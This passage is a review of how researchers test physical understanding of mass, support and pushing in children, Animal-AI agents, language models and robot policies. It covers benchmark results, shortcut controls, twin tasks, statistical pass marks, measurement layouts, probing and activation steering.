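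The overall gap between the children and the agents is a poor measure of which group learns better, because they had such different experience to learn from. The differences between levels are more informative. Clumsiness with the controls or an unfamiliar game would hold a child back in every level, while a lack of practice with the real world would hold an agent back mainly in levels that call for it. The agents kept up with the children when they only had to drive to visible food, but fell far behind when a wall stood in the way.

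A comparison between a child and an agent would be fairer if neither could answer from past experience, as with two identical-looking grey boxes of different mass. The tester could then count how many pushes each needed before choosing the right box.

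## Testing general-purpose models and robots

A large language model has learned from a great deal of text about people pushing boxes, and often from pictures and videos too, but it has never pushed a box itself. Children have handled real objects for years, and trained agents have practised in the arena.

Written tests mainly measure what a model has picked up in this way. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* describes one of them, PIQA, which has more than 16,000 questions about everyday problems. In one question, the model has to choose whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a rubbish bag or a tin can and tying it with a rubber band. It could answer correctly just from having read about bags and cans. The question also names the objects that matter, whereas an agent in a room has to pick them out for itself.

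The text a model has read makes its scores harder to interpret. A model that writes that heavy things are hard to push may only be repeating a common fact, and may still drive into a heavy block until time runs out. It may also have read about the test, since the organisers have published all 900 Animal-AI tasks. The two-box trial works fairly well despite this problem, because the model can't tell which box is heavier from anything it has read, as long as the tester's instructions don't reveal the answer.

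### Steering the Animal-AI agent with scripts

In 2024, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks the children had played. Each model tried every task three times. It steered the agent by writing short scripts, using commands to move a number of body lengths, turn a number of degrees, and write down its reasoning. After each script, the model received a single picture and wrote the next script, up to 30 scripts per task.

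The models completed some tasks in Levels 1 and 2, where the agent drives to visible food or chooses between rewards. They rarely passed tasks in the harder levels, including those that involve pushing. Children did better than the models on every level, and no model beat the top ten agents from the 2019 competition on any level.

The controls explain some of these failures. The models received no observations while a script was running, so an agent that turned 180 degrees could turn past food on its right without detecting it. Momentum also carried the agent further than the script specified. Models often lined up slightly off and narrowly missed the food.

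The instructions probably made this worse by forbidding turns of less than 25 degrees. From 15 body lengths away, a 25-degree turn shifts the agent's aim by about 7 body lengths. A model that obeyed could make a smaller correction only by combining two large turns in opposite directions. The children could adjust their course at any moment and, unlike the models, didn't start each task afresh.

The same instructions told the models much of the physics. They explained that the agent could climb purple ramps but could not pass through transparent walls. They also said that it could push the grey blocks, "but they are heavy!", and advised adding extra steps when pushing. The remark about weight would spoil a two-box trial, because the arena has both light and heavy grey blocks, and a model that treated them all as heavy would have little reason to compare them.

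In a second experiment, the models also received a worked example with pictures, in which the agent crashes through some piled boxes and then turns round to check that it has moved them. They received this example only on the three easiest levels, where it made no notable difference overall. A lack of information about the objects was therefore probably not the models' main problem on those levels.

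The three models are now more than two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Anyone repeating the experiment with a current model should leave out the remark about heavy blocks, allow small turns, and send pictures while the agent is moving.

### Describing a task, planning it and doing it

More recent tests measure what a model can describe separately from what it can do. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has 35 tasks for simulated robot arms, each of which depends on a physical fact the robot has to work out. Five vision-language models first described what made each task difficult and then wrote a plan. People graded the descriptions and the plans.

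One of the models, GPT-5.5, also tried to carry out 16 of the tasks. It chose from eight commands, such as closing the gripper or lifting. After each command, it received new pictures and a reading of the force on the robot's wrist. Maurya and colleagues separately trained three robot policies on demonstrations of the tasks.

The table covers the tasks closest to mass, support, pushing and tools.

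| Task | GPT-5.5's description | GPT-5.5's plan | GPT-5.5's success in acting | Best trained policy's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort three identical-looking cubes by weight | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Level a seesaw with a counterweight of unknown mass | 80% | 80% | Not tried | 13% |
| Use a row of blocks to push another block into a distant goal | 100% | 100% | Not tried | 8% |
| Pull in a cube with a hook, then pick it up | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
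| Balance a rod on a ridge 12 millimetres wide | 90% | 88% | 0% | 71% |
| Stack objects of different shapes | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Topple a chain of dominoes to move a target | 90% | 90% | 100% | 73% |

The cube-sorting task is similar to the two-box trial. The robot must put cubes of 50, 100 and 200 grams in three zones, from lightest to heaviest. The cubes look the same, but lifting them adds about 0.5, 1 and 2 newtons to the force on the robot's wrist. All five models scored at least 90% for their descriptions and their plans, so their answers reflected that the robot had to lift the cubes to compare them.

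GPT-5.5 never completed the task, even when the program gave it the exact position of every object. This suggests that it had trouble handling the cubes or ran out of commands, not necessarily that it misjudged the weights. A robot that handled the cubes perfectly and guessed their order would succeed in one trial out of six. The default limit was 24 commands, and a robot needs at least about that many to weigh all three cubes before placing any of them.

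The trained policies also scored zero, but they did not receive the force reading, so they had almost no way to weigh a cube. Their scores are not evidence that robot policies can't learn about weight.

GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with a single chain of dominoes. An inaccurate push does little harm there, because the robot can push again. It succeeded at all on only two other tasks out of the 16. One was a choice between several domino chains, and the other was a simple lifting task with the camera images turned upside down.

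In one pair of tasks, the prompt affected how much physics a model seemed to know. The robot had to balance a rod on a ridge, which was 12 millimetres wide in one task and 8 in the other. The narrow ridge ought to be harder, but its prompt encouraged the model to think about the centre of mass. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for describing the problem rose from 13% with the wide ridge to 77% with the narrow one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for its plans rose from 23% to 83%.

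These models seem to have learned the rule about the centre of mass but often failed to use it without a hint. GPT-5.5, which already did well on the wide ridge, scored somewhat lower on the narrow one. A prompt that tests whether a model uses the centre of mass without a hint shouldn't mention it.

### Measuring a hidden mass

An agent can sort cubes just by comparing them, but it can also be asked to measure a mass. In *EmbodiedLab*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a simulated laboratory with 35 experiments in mechanics, electricity, optics, heat and chemistry. A model writes code to move a robot arm and reads the instruments through three cameras. It is given the goal but has to choose the method. The hidden values change every time, so it can't rely on remembered answers.

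In one experiment, the model has to find the mass of a cart on an air track to within 0.5%. The track supports the carts on a cushion of air, which removes nearly all of the friction. If a cart of known mass *m*₁ moves at speed *u* and hits an unknown cart at rest, the unknown mass is

*m*₂ = *m*₁(*u* − *v*₁) / *v*₂

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the two carts after the collision. For example, suppose a cart of 0.2 kilograms slows from 0.5 to 0.1 metres per second and sends the other cart off at 0.25. The unknown mass is then 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.32 kilograms. No outside force may act on either cart during the collision, so the robot has to let go in time.

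In another experiment, the model must find an object's friction on a slope, and in a third it must locate a centre of mass to within 0.3 millimetres. These tasks require much more precision than choosing the heavier of two blocks, but the strict error limits are not the main reason models fail. When Gao and colleagues recalculated the results of the 30 measuring tasks with ten times as much allowed error, the average success rate rose only from 19.3% to 20.7%.

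Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the seven models, succeeding in 41.4% of all experiments. GPT-6 Astra followed with 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 25.7%, and none of the other four exceeded 8.6%. To succeed, a model had to submit a correct result with evidence from its own readings and put the equipment back in place. Only 12 of the 35 experiments are about mechanics, so these totals are indirect evidence about mass. But they show that the best current models can sometimes plan and carry out a whole physical measurement without being told how.

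### Stacking and building

Unlike a language model, a generalist robot policy can't explain what it is trying to do, so a tester has to infer what it knows from how it behaves. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these policies in simulated rooms, without training them on the tasks. One task was to stack two to four blocks of different sizes, with the larger blocks underneath. The best policies succeeded in 0.2% of 1,000 arrangements.

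Guru and colleagues designed this as a test of whether a policy knows which block can support which, but the score is so low that the policies must have failed mainly at stacking itself. A robot that stacked well but chose the order at random would be right half the time with two blocks, a sixth of the time with three and a twenty-fourth of the time with four. If trials with two, three and four blocks were equally common, it would succeed in about 24% of them.

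The size rule is also only a rule of thumb, because a large block can rest on a smaller one if its centre of mass is above the smaller block. A policy could follow the rule perfectly and still not understand support. Guru and colleagues hope to add intuitive physics later, and none of their eight tasks is about weight.

Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *Benchmarking Physical Agency*, tested 13 systems, including language models and robot policies, on 60 tasks in simulated homes. Seven of the tasks mainly test physical reasoning. In one, the robot has to collect a board and two boxes from separate counters and stack them in an order that will stay up. In the main run, no system made measurable progress on six of the seven. GPT-6.1 Sol completed the seventh by building a three-object tower, but failed it when Zhou and colleagues repeated the tasks with a different random seed.

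GPT-6.1 Sol built the tower so that it stood, but then gave the wrong answer when asked which order would be the most stable. The usual mismatch is the reverse, with a model describing the physics correctly but failing to act on it. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in only one of two attempts, however, so luck may have played a part.

In the task of stacking different shapes, some models made mistakes before the robot moved. Four of the five models that Maurya and colleagues tested scored 25% or less for describing what would make the stack stable, and their plans scored below 7%. Poor control of the robot can't explain these scores. The models either lacked the relevant knowledge or didn't apply it, as with the rod on the wide ridge.

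A trained policy can do well on the task it learned but much worse on a variation of it. After training, a policy called π0.5 balanced the rod on the wide ridge in 71% of trials, but in only 12% under changed conditions. The paper's main text describes the change as a shift in the centre of mass, while its detailed specification describes new orientations of the rod and the ridge. If only the orientations changed, the drop is evidence that the skill is narrow, but not specifically that the policy doesn't understand balance.

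In bridge building, the strength of the parts also matters. In one experiment designed by Gao and colleagues, a model must use no more than 50 grams of material to build a bridge that carries at least 90% of the load the strongest possible bridge could carry. The pieces are made of four materials whose strengths the model isn't told. It can test pieces, but testing destroys them. A textbook design that assumes average strengths would succeed in only a fifth of cases, even if the robot built it perfectly, so the model has good reason to test pieces.

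Few models got that far. The bridge is one of five tasks that ask for the best possible result. In two-thirds of the runs on these tasks, the model never measured a design of its own. It often failed earlier because a part was not in place.

### Pushing, hooks and handles

The hook task in the table above is a robot's version of pulling food with a U-shaped block. A cube lies beyond the arm's reach, but the arm can reach an L-shaped hook. The robot has only one gripper, so after pulling the cube closer with the hook, it must put the hook down before picking up the cube.

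All of the models identified the hook as useful, but some of their plans left out the switch from the hook to the cube. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80% for its descriptions and 40% for its plans, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% and 60%. GPT-5.5's plans were always correct, but it never got the cube.

The row-of-blocks task tests whether a robot can push one object with another. The robot must arrange loose blocks into a chain and push one end so that the far end moves a red block into the goal. GPT-5.5 described this perfectly, and three of the other four models scored at least 97%. The best of the trained policies succeeded 8% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting, because the policies and the language models are different systems.

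Everyday objects also test whether a robot takes account of how an object can be used. In another task, Guru and colleagues told robot policies to pick up objects such as a hot pan or a mug to hand to someone. The robot had to hold the object by a suitable part, such as the handle. The best policy, DreamZero, succeeded in 26.6% of trials. Success rates roughly doubled when any grip counted, so the policies could often pick up the object but held it by a suitable part in only about half of those cases.

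Guru and colleagues tried telling the policies to pick up the hot pan by its handle, but it made little difference. Not knowing that hot pans burn was therefore probably not the main reason the policies failed. They seem to have had trouble connecting the words to a particular grip. All five had trained on a collection of robot recordings in which the instructions almost never mention where to hold an object.

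### Correct answers and failed actions

Comparing written answers with actions is fairest when both come from the same system in the same situation. Zhou and colleagues did this by asking eight language models questions at the end of each episode, such as what had been in the room and what had changed. The models answered every question correctly in 347 of 480 episodes. In 249 of those (72%), they had made no measurable progress on the physical task.

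For comparison, the models made no progress in 76% of all episodes. From these numbers, the rate works out at about 88% for episodes with at least one wrong answer. The models therefore did somewhat better at acting when they answered correctly, but a tester who knew only their answers could easily overestimate what they could do.

Most of the questions were about where things were rather than how they would behave. The gap is therefore mainly between describing a room and changing it. It is weaker evidence of whether a model that knows physics can use that knowledge.

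The strongest system overall, Claude Fable 5.2, achieved 13 of the 60 goals, including one that was already met at the start. It did well compared with the others at finding objects and remembering what had changed, but made no progress on the seven physical-reasoning tasks. An overall ranking of robots or models is therefore a poor substitute for their results on the support tasks.

### Perception, control and physical knowledge

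Gao and colleagues give the clearest evidence of why models fail. They took five of their experiments, one from each branch of science, and did different parts of the work for the models.

| What the model had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Move the robot and read the instruments, using a method it was given | 20% | 0% | 0% |
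| Choose the method and read the instruments, while the program made every movement | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Only read the instruments and calculate the result | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Only calculate the result from written readings, in 27 experiments | 96% | 96% | 100% |

The large jump comes when the program takes over the movements. In the mechanics experiment among the five, for example, the model has to find the stiffness of a spring by putting weights on a tray and reading how far the spring stretches. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded at this, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 always failed until the program moved the weights for them. The exact percentages are uncertain, because each experiment seems to have had only about two runs per condition.

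Controlling the robot is the main obstacle in these experiments. Most problems start on contact, when parts slip out of the gripper or tip over. Giving the models exact distances and a program that plans collision-free paths raised their success rates by at most 10 percentage points. Ready-made skills for grasping and placing helped the four weaker models more, raising their success rates on the measuring tasks by 10 to 27 points.

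The strongest models handled the equipment better than the others. Gao and colleagues found that slipped grasps, tipped parts and missed buttons caused 45% to 62% of the four weaker models' failures, but only 19% to 28% of the three strongest models' failures. Their other failures in acting were arm collisions and parts put down in the wrong place.

**Perception** problems cause some failures. In cluttered scenes, the robot policies that Guru and colleagues tested often reached for the wrong object, and their success rates fell by more than half when five or more other objects were near the target. Language models also had trouble recognizing what a robot had done. After viewing recordings, four of them chose one of five descriptions of the outcome, and the best was right about 52% of the time on average.

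When the gripper had touched nothing, Gemini 3.1 reported more than half the time that it had touched an object. This mistake matters particularly for judging weight, because a model that makes it in a two-box trial could miss a box and conclude that the box was too heavy to move.

In one task, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol reports from the robot's controller on whether each movement had finished and why it had stopped. The model placed the object successfully within 41 decisions with these reports, but without them it had no confirmed placement after 52. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that some apparent failures of control begin when the model doesn't know what its last movement did.

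**Physical knowledge** is harder to assess, because a robot that drops a weight in the first minute fails before the model has to use a formula. Gao and colleagues assigned each failed run to the first serious mistake that the model did not correct. Wrong conclusions or calculations caused at most a quarter of any model's failures, while mistakes in handling the equipment caused 62% to 80%. The method probably undercounts gaps in knowledge for the weaker models, which failed early most often.

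The runs in which the program made the movements avoided much of this problem. Some of the remaining failures were mistakes of perception, such as measuring a lens position from a blurred image. Others involved physics, as in the heat experiment, where models got the wrong result because they had not corrected for heat lost to the surroundings.

Written instructions did not prevent such mistakes. All three models did slightly or considerably worse when given both the method and the movements than when they chose their own method. In one of the extra failures, a model followed the steps but read the pointer before the tray had stopped moving.

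## Telling knowledge of physics from shortcuts and poor control

A robot may drop a cube even though it knows which one is heavier, or pick the right cube without knowing anything about weight. A success rate alone can't separate these cases, so a tester needs extra trials in which shortcuts, poor control and real knowledge would each produce a different score.

A well-known example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was reacting to small movements by the people asking the questions. Voudouris and colleagues note that neural networks often learn a similar shortcut, relying on a cue that happens to go with the right answer in training and failing when the cue changes.

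### Controls that catch shortcuts

Suppose an agent has to pick the heavier of two blocks. In matched trials the heavier block is also the bigger one, and in mismatched trials it is the smaller one. An agent that always picks the bigger block scores 100% on the matched trials and 0% on the mismatched ones. If nine trials in ten are matched, it still scores 90% overall. The tester should use equal numbers of both kinds of trial and report the two scores separately.

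Some test worlds contain only matched trials. Xu (2026) points out in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* that every object in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, has the same density. An object's mass therefore depends only on its volume, so a robot that judged weight by volume would never be wrong.

The next table shows how several simple habits would do if the tester also balanced sides and colours.

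| What the agent goes by | Bigger block is heavier | Smaller block is heavier | Both have the same mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100% | 0% | Always takes the bigger one |
| Side | 50% | 50% | Always takes the one on its favourite side |
| Colour | 50% | 50% | Always takes its favourite colour |
| Mass, found by pushing | 100% | 100% | Has no steady preference |

Equal-mass trials are useful because they have no right answer. An agent that compares masses should have no reason to favour either block, and may test them for longer. If an agent chooses the bigger block in 19 trials out of 20, size is affecting its choice, even if it also does fairly well on the mismatched trials.

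Mismatched trials are easy to build in the Animal-AI Environment because a block's mass doesn't depend on its size. But drag grows with size, so the tester should first check that the small heavy block is slower to move than the large light one. The tester should also vary friction separately.

In half of the test trials, the tester should also swap the colours the blocks had in training. Both blocks need the same surface texture.

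Testing a hand-coded agent with no knowledge of physics shows how much of the score an agent can earn by exploiting the layout. For example, it could drive to the nearest block, push for 40 steps, and go to the other gap if it hasn't got through. It would pass every trial that leaves enough time for both routes. If it passes 70% of trials and a trained agent passes 72%, the trained agent's score is no evidence that it understands weight. A shorter time limit would make it harder to pass by trying both routes, but it must leave time for a brief test push.

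Tests that use language also need controls for wording. Xu had six generalist robot policies move sealed containers in LIBERO under four conditions. The instructions for a milk carton, for example, called it "milk", "carton of milk", "empty carton of milk" or "full carton of milk". The carton looked the same in all four conditions and weighed 32 grams in all but the "full" condition, where it weighed 309 grams.

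Across 13 such tasks, a policy called SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time with the original instruction and 12% with the full containers. Most of this drop came from the unfamiliar wording rather than the extra weight, because calling the containers "empty", without changing their weight, lowered success nearly as much. For every policy, success with the full containers was at most 8 percentage points below success with the "empty" ones.

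### Twin tasks for agents that steer badly

Poor control causes the opposite error, in which a tester concludes that an agent lacks knowledge when it only lacks skill. Testers can guard against this with a twin task that requires the same movements as the main task but no physical knowledge.

The twin of the two-block trial would be identical except for a small piece of yellow food in front of the light block. In Animal-AI, yellow food adds points without ending the episode, so it leads the agent to the correct gap. The agent must still push the block through, get past it and reach the green food, but it no longer has to work out which block is light.

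Suppose the agent passes the twin 40% of the time and the main task 36% of the time. A score of 36% looks poor, but even perfect knowledge of weight would probably have brought the agent only about 40%. If a wrong choice always costs it the trial, and it steers equally well in both tasks, its rate of right choices is

0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9

An agent that guessed between the blocks would choose correctly half the time and pass only 20% of main trials, so a score of 36% is quite good evidence of this agent's knowledge. If each task had 50 trials, the agent would have passed 18 on the main task and 20 on the other. An agent with a true pass rate of 20% would pass 18 or more out of 50 less than 1% of the time.

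Suppose another agent passes the twin 85% of the time and the main task 10% of the time. Poor steering can't explain that gap. The agent chooses the right block only about 12% of the time (10/85), far less often than it would by guessing, so it probably has a rule that points to the wrong block. If the light block was the bigger one in most of those trials, the agent may be avoiding big blocks. If an agent passes neither task, the tester can't tell what it knows.

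Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) use the same idea to test whether agents keep track of hidden food in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. In their Animal-AI task, food drops behind one of several screens and the agent has to choose a ramp, knowing which matters because it can't return from the wrong one. The battery has 359 versions that require the agent to keep track of hidden food and 239 in which the food stays visible. An agent that fails both kinds may simply have trouble using the ramps.

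Even in a carefully controlled test, one odd choice in a control trial is weak evidence that an agent doesn't understand the physics. Voudouris and colleagues mention an experiment in which adults sometimes avoided a trap that was harmless because it was on top of a tube, even though they knew that things don't fall up. An agent that avoids a harmless penalty zone may likewise know that the zone can't affect the food.

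### How many right answers are enough

An agent that guesses between two blocks will sometimes do well. In 12 trials there are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns of right and wrong. Of these, 66 have exactly ten right, 12 have eleven and 1 has twelve. The chance of getting ten or more right by guessing is therefore

(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 1.9%

An agent that guesses between two blocks will get nine or more right out of 12 about 7% of the time, often enough that a lucky pass is a real concern. With three blocks, guessing succeeds less often, and getting eight or more right out of 12 is about as unlikely as getting ten or more right with two blocks.

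The calculation assumes one agent and one test. If 68 agents all guess, there is about a 73% chance that at least one gets ten or more right. A tester who picks the best of many agents, or the best of many saved versions of one agent, should retest it on new trials.

Failing to reach the pass mark doesn't prove ignorance either. An agent that chooses correctly 75% of the time will get at least ten of 12 trials right in only 39% of tests. With 48 trials and a pass mark of 32, the same agent would pass more than 90% of the time, and an agent that guesses would be slightly less likely to pass than with 12 trials. Simulated trials take little compute, so there is rarely a good reason to stop at 12.

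The trials also need to differ. If a network always takes the action it rates highest and the simulator is exactly repeatable, 12 runs of the same layout will all give the same result, so 12 correct runs are no stronger evidence than one.

Varied trials solve that problem, but they still test only one subject. Voudouris and colleagues compare the three versions of each Animal-AI Testbed task to repeated trials on the same animal. A neural network starts with random numbers, and training adds more randomness, so two networks trained the same way can behave differently. Even if a thousand trials show that one network can weigh blocks, the training method may not usually produce networks that can.

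To study a training method, the tester has to train several networks from different random starting points and count each as one subject. If a network with no knowledge of weight is as likely to score above 50% as below it, the chance that five such networks all score above 50% is 1 in 32, or about 3%. A company that wants to use one particular robot controller only needs to test that one network on many varied trials.

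*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports that its video model correctly predicted that a light object would move when a heavier one ran into it, and that a heavy object would stay put when a lighter one did. The paper appropriately calls this result preliminary because the sample was small and used a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

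### Measurement layouts

Twin tasks isolate one ability. When a task depends on several abilities, a tester can instead combine evidence from many tasks with different demands. Burden and colleagues call their method for doing this a measurement layout. They applied it to 68 agents from the 2019 Animal-AI competition, using 69 of the simpler tasks, in which the agent has to find and reach food. The method has four steps.

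1. The tester labels the demands of each task. Here the labels are the size of the food, its distance, whether it starts in front of the agent, beside it or behind it, and whether it is to the left or right.

2. The tester writes down how success depends on those demands and on the agent's abilities. For navigation, the agent's margin is its ability minus the distance of the food, with food behind it counting as half as far again. A preference for one side adds to the margin on that side and subtracts from it on the other. A formula turns the margin into a probability:

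 chance of navigating successfully = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−margin))

A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of navigating successfully, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of −2 gives 12%. A similar formula compares the agent's visual ability with how small the food is. The layout multiplies the two chances because good navigation can't make up for not seeing the food. An agent with an 80% chance of navigating successfully and a 50% chance of seeing the food has a 40% chance of success overall, before an adjustment for random noise.

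3. A program works backwards from the results to each agent's profile. It begins by treating all levels of ability as equally likely, then gives more weight to the levels that would have made the observed passes and failures likely. If an agent fails mainly when food is far away, the program lowers its estimate of navigation. If the agent fails mainly when food is small, it lowers the estimate of vision.

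4. The tester uses the profile to predict results on tasks that the program hasn't seen.

The profiles showed differences between agents with the same overall score. The agents UniboTeam and doot both passed 78% of the tasks and had similar visual ability, but UniboTeam's estimated navigation ability was 2.9 and doot's was 4.0, on a scale that ends at 5.3. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.6 or 0.7, so the true gap could be much smaller.

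An agent called Thursday seemed to have a strong bias of 1.14 units of distance to the right. Burden and colleagues also report a strong bias of 0.78 to the left in an agent called KoozytHiperdyne, but the uncertainty in that estimate is larger than the estimate itself, so this agent may have had no bias. The two best agents in the competition, Trrrrr and ironbar, passed 99% of these tasks and scored near the top of both scales, so finding their limits would require harder tasks.

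Burden and colleagues tested the predictions on a random fifth of the tasks, which they had held back, and repeated this 15 times. They scored each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, so lower scores are better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the agent passes and 0.64 if it fails. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the profiles predicted results better than the agent's average pass rate did. For agents that nearly always passed or nearly always failed, the average pass rate already predicted most results, which left little room for improvement.

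Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition's agents, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. One team simulated the results of 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses on the hidden-food tasks. Another team used a larger layout to infer those strengths and weaknesses from the results. It described about 75% of the agents correctly, and did especially well with agents that understood hidden objects but had some other weakness.

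It failed to identify the "fraudsters", simulated agents that used tricks such as going to where they last saw the food. No label in the layout could distinguish such a trick from an understanding of hidden objects. It also assessed an agent that did well in only one kind of hidden-food task incorrectly, because the labels didn't include the kind of task.

Each layout of the two-block trial would need labels for the mass ratio, which block is bigger, the friction under each block and the steering required. The measure of the agent's weighing ability would be the smallest mass ratio it can reliably detect. Without the friction label, an agent that just avoids whatever slides badly would also be wrongly credited with judging mass.

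### Reading mass from inside the agent

Researchers can look inside an artificial agent in a way that they can't with a child or a crow. They record the activity of its network as it pushes blocks of known mass, then train a small separate program, called a probe, to estimate the mass from that activity. The agent's own network stays fixed. A typical probe multiplies each number in the recorded activity *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

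estimated mass = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The probe should be simple, because a powerful one could compute the mass from traces of how the block moved, even if the agent never did. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a linear probe like this can succeed only if the network already holds the information as a separable variable. The tester should also train the same probe on the raw observations, to see what the network has added, and test both probes on new episodes.

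For some years, probes have found information about mass in trained agents. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports predicting a cube's mass from the memory of the network controlling the hand with 50% to 60% accuracy, and its size with over 80%. Nobody had trained the network to store either. The paper suggests that size mattered more for the hand's task, since increasing a cube's size makes its faces harder to turn than increasing its mass does.

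A probe may detect which object is heavier from a signal that has nothing to do with weighing objects. Xu trained probes on seven robot policies to tell which of two objects was heavier. Probes that used the activity linked to the words naming an object were right about 69% of the time on new objects, compared with 50% for guessing. That signal could come entirely from training on text about objects such as mugs and apples.

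People lift heavier objects more slowly, but the policies didn't seem to account for weight. When Xu made containers heavier, most of the six policies tested sent the arm much the same commands just after gripping as they did with the original container. SmolVLA lifted the heavier containers more slowly, but it also slowed down when the instruction called the container "empty". Two others lifted faster when the container was visibly full.

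Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, distinguish more directly between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. They trained world models in a simulation where a finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag (how quickly they slow down) and stiffness. They then measured how well a probe could read mass from the models and how much the models' predictions depended on mass.

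The table compares a baseline model, one that was also trained to predict quantities calculated from the hidden properties, and one that received the true properties as an input. Each figure is an average over three separately trained copies of a model.

| Measurement | Baseline | Extra training targets | Given the true properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads mass (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
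| How much the predicted effect of a push depends on mass (1 matches the simulator) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Error in the predicted effect of a push (0 is exact) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The extra targets made mass almost five times as readable but did not make the model's predictions of a push's effect more accurate. The problem was mostly in the part of the model that makes predictions. Tan and colleagues froze the rest of the model, which kept the stored information the same, and trained new prediction parts. Those trained on the effects of pushes had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.34 for those trained to predict the model's future internal state.

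Probe results for drag did not match how well two models predicted its effects. In one model, probes recovered much less about drag than the observations contained, yet the model correctly predicted shorter glides for objects with more drag. In the other, a probe recovered drag almost perfectly from gliding objects, but the model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses a property, or uses it correctly.

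### Changing the signal

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a signal by altering the signal and observing how the agent acts. For example, if a probe decodes a block's mass along some direction in the network's activity, they can shift the activity along that direction, as if the block had felt heavier, and see what the agent does next.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. Probes predicted which way the agent planned to push a box off each square much more accurately from the agent's internal state than from the board alone. The researchers then built levels in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route, and without intervention the agent took the short one.

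They altered the activity so that the probe would read a plan for the long route. The agent then pushed the box along that route in 56%, 73% and 81% of levels when they altered the network's first, second and third layers, respectively. Random changes of about the same size had the same effect in 32%, 31% and 4% of levels. The third layer gives the clearest evidence because random changes hardly ever worked there. The agent evidently used these signals to decide where to push, but Sokoban's boxes all move equally easily, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent understands weight.

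Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, changed the direction of a rolling ball in three video-generating models by shifting the models' internal activity. They chose cases in which the ball would normally roll left. Shifting the activity towards "right" reversed the ball in some cases in all three models, while shifting it towards "left" never did. Asking for a ball that rolls right worked less often than the shift, succeeding in 30% of cases in one model and in 4% or less in the others.

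Their probes could also read momentum, which is mass times velocity. But in their scenes a ball's mass depended on its size, so a probe could have succeeded by reading size and speed. The momentum probes were among the least reliable when the scene changed. A tester who wants to read mass has to vary it independently of size here too.

An edit to a model's hidden state should change one property and leave the rest alone. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested this in a model of two colliding objects. They made one edit meant to alter an object's velocity, then let the model predict the next 12 steps without help. The predictions followed the path expected from the new velocity, and the edit passed comparisons with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. Edits to an object's position failed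 the checks for specificity.

A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the network may use the variable but store it in a slightly different direction from the one the probe found. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that a probe can read a variable well even when editing along the probe's direction doesn't change the output as it should.

None of these edits changed a stored mass. A tester could try this in the arena by letting an agent nudge a light block and then shifting the agent's memory towards "heavy". If the agent uses that signal, it should leave the block and go to the other gap. A random shift of the same size should make little difference, and a shift towards "light" should make the agent keep pushing. The tester would then repeat the shift towards "heavy" in a task where the agent needs a heavy block to stop a ball. If the agent uses the same record of the block's weight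 in both tasks, it should choose the light block, which the ball would knock aside.
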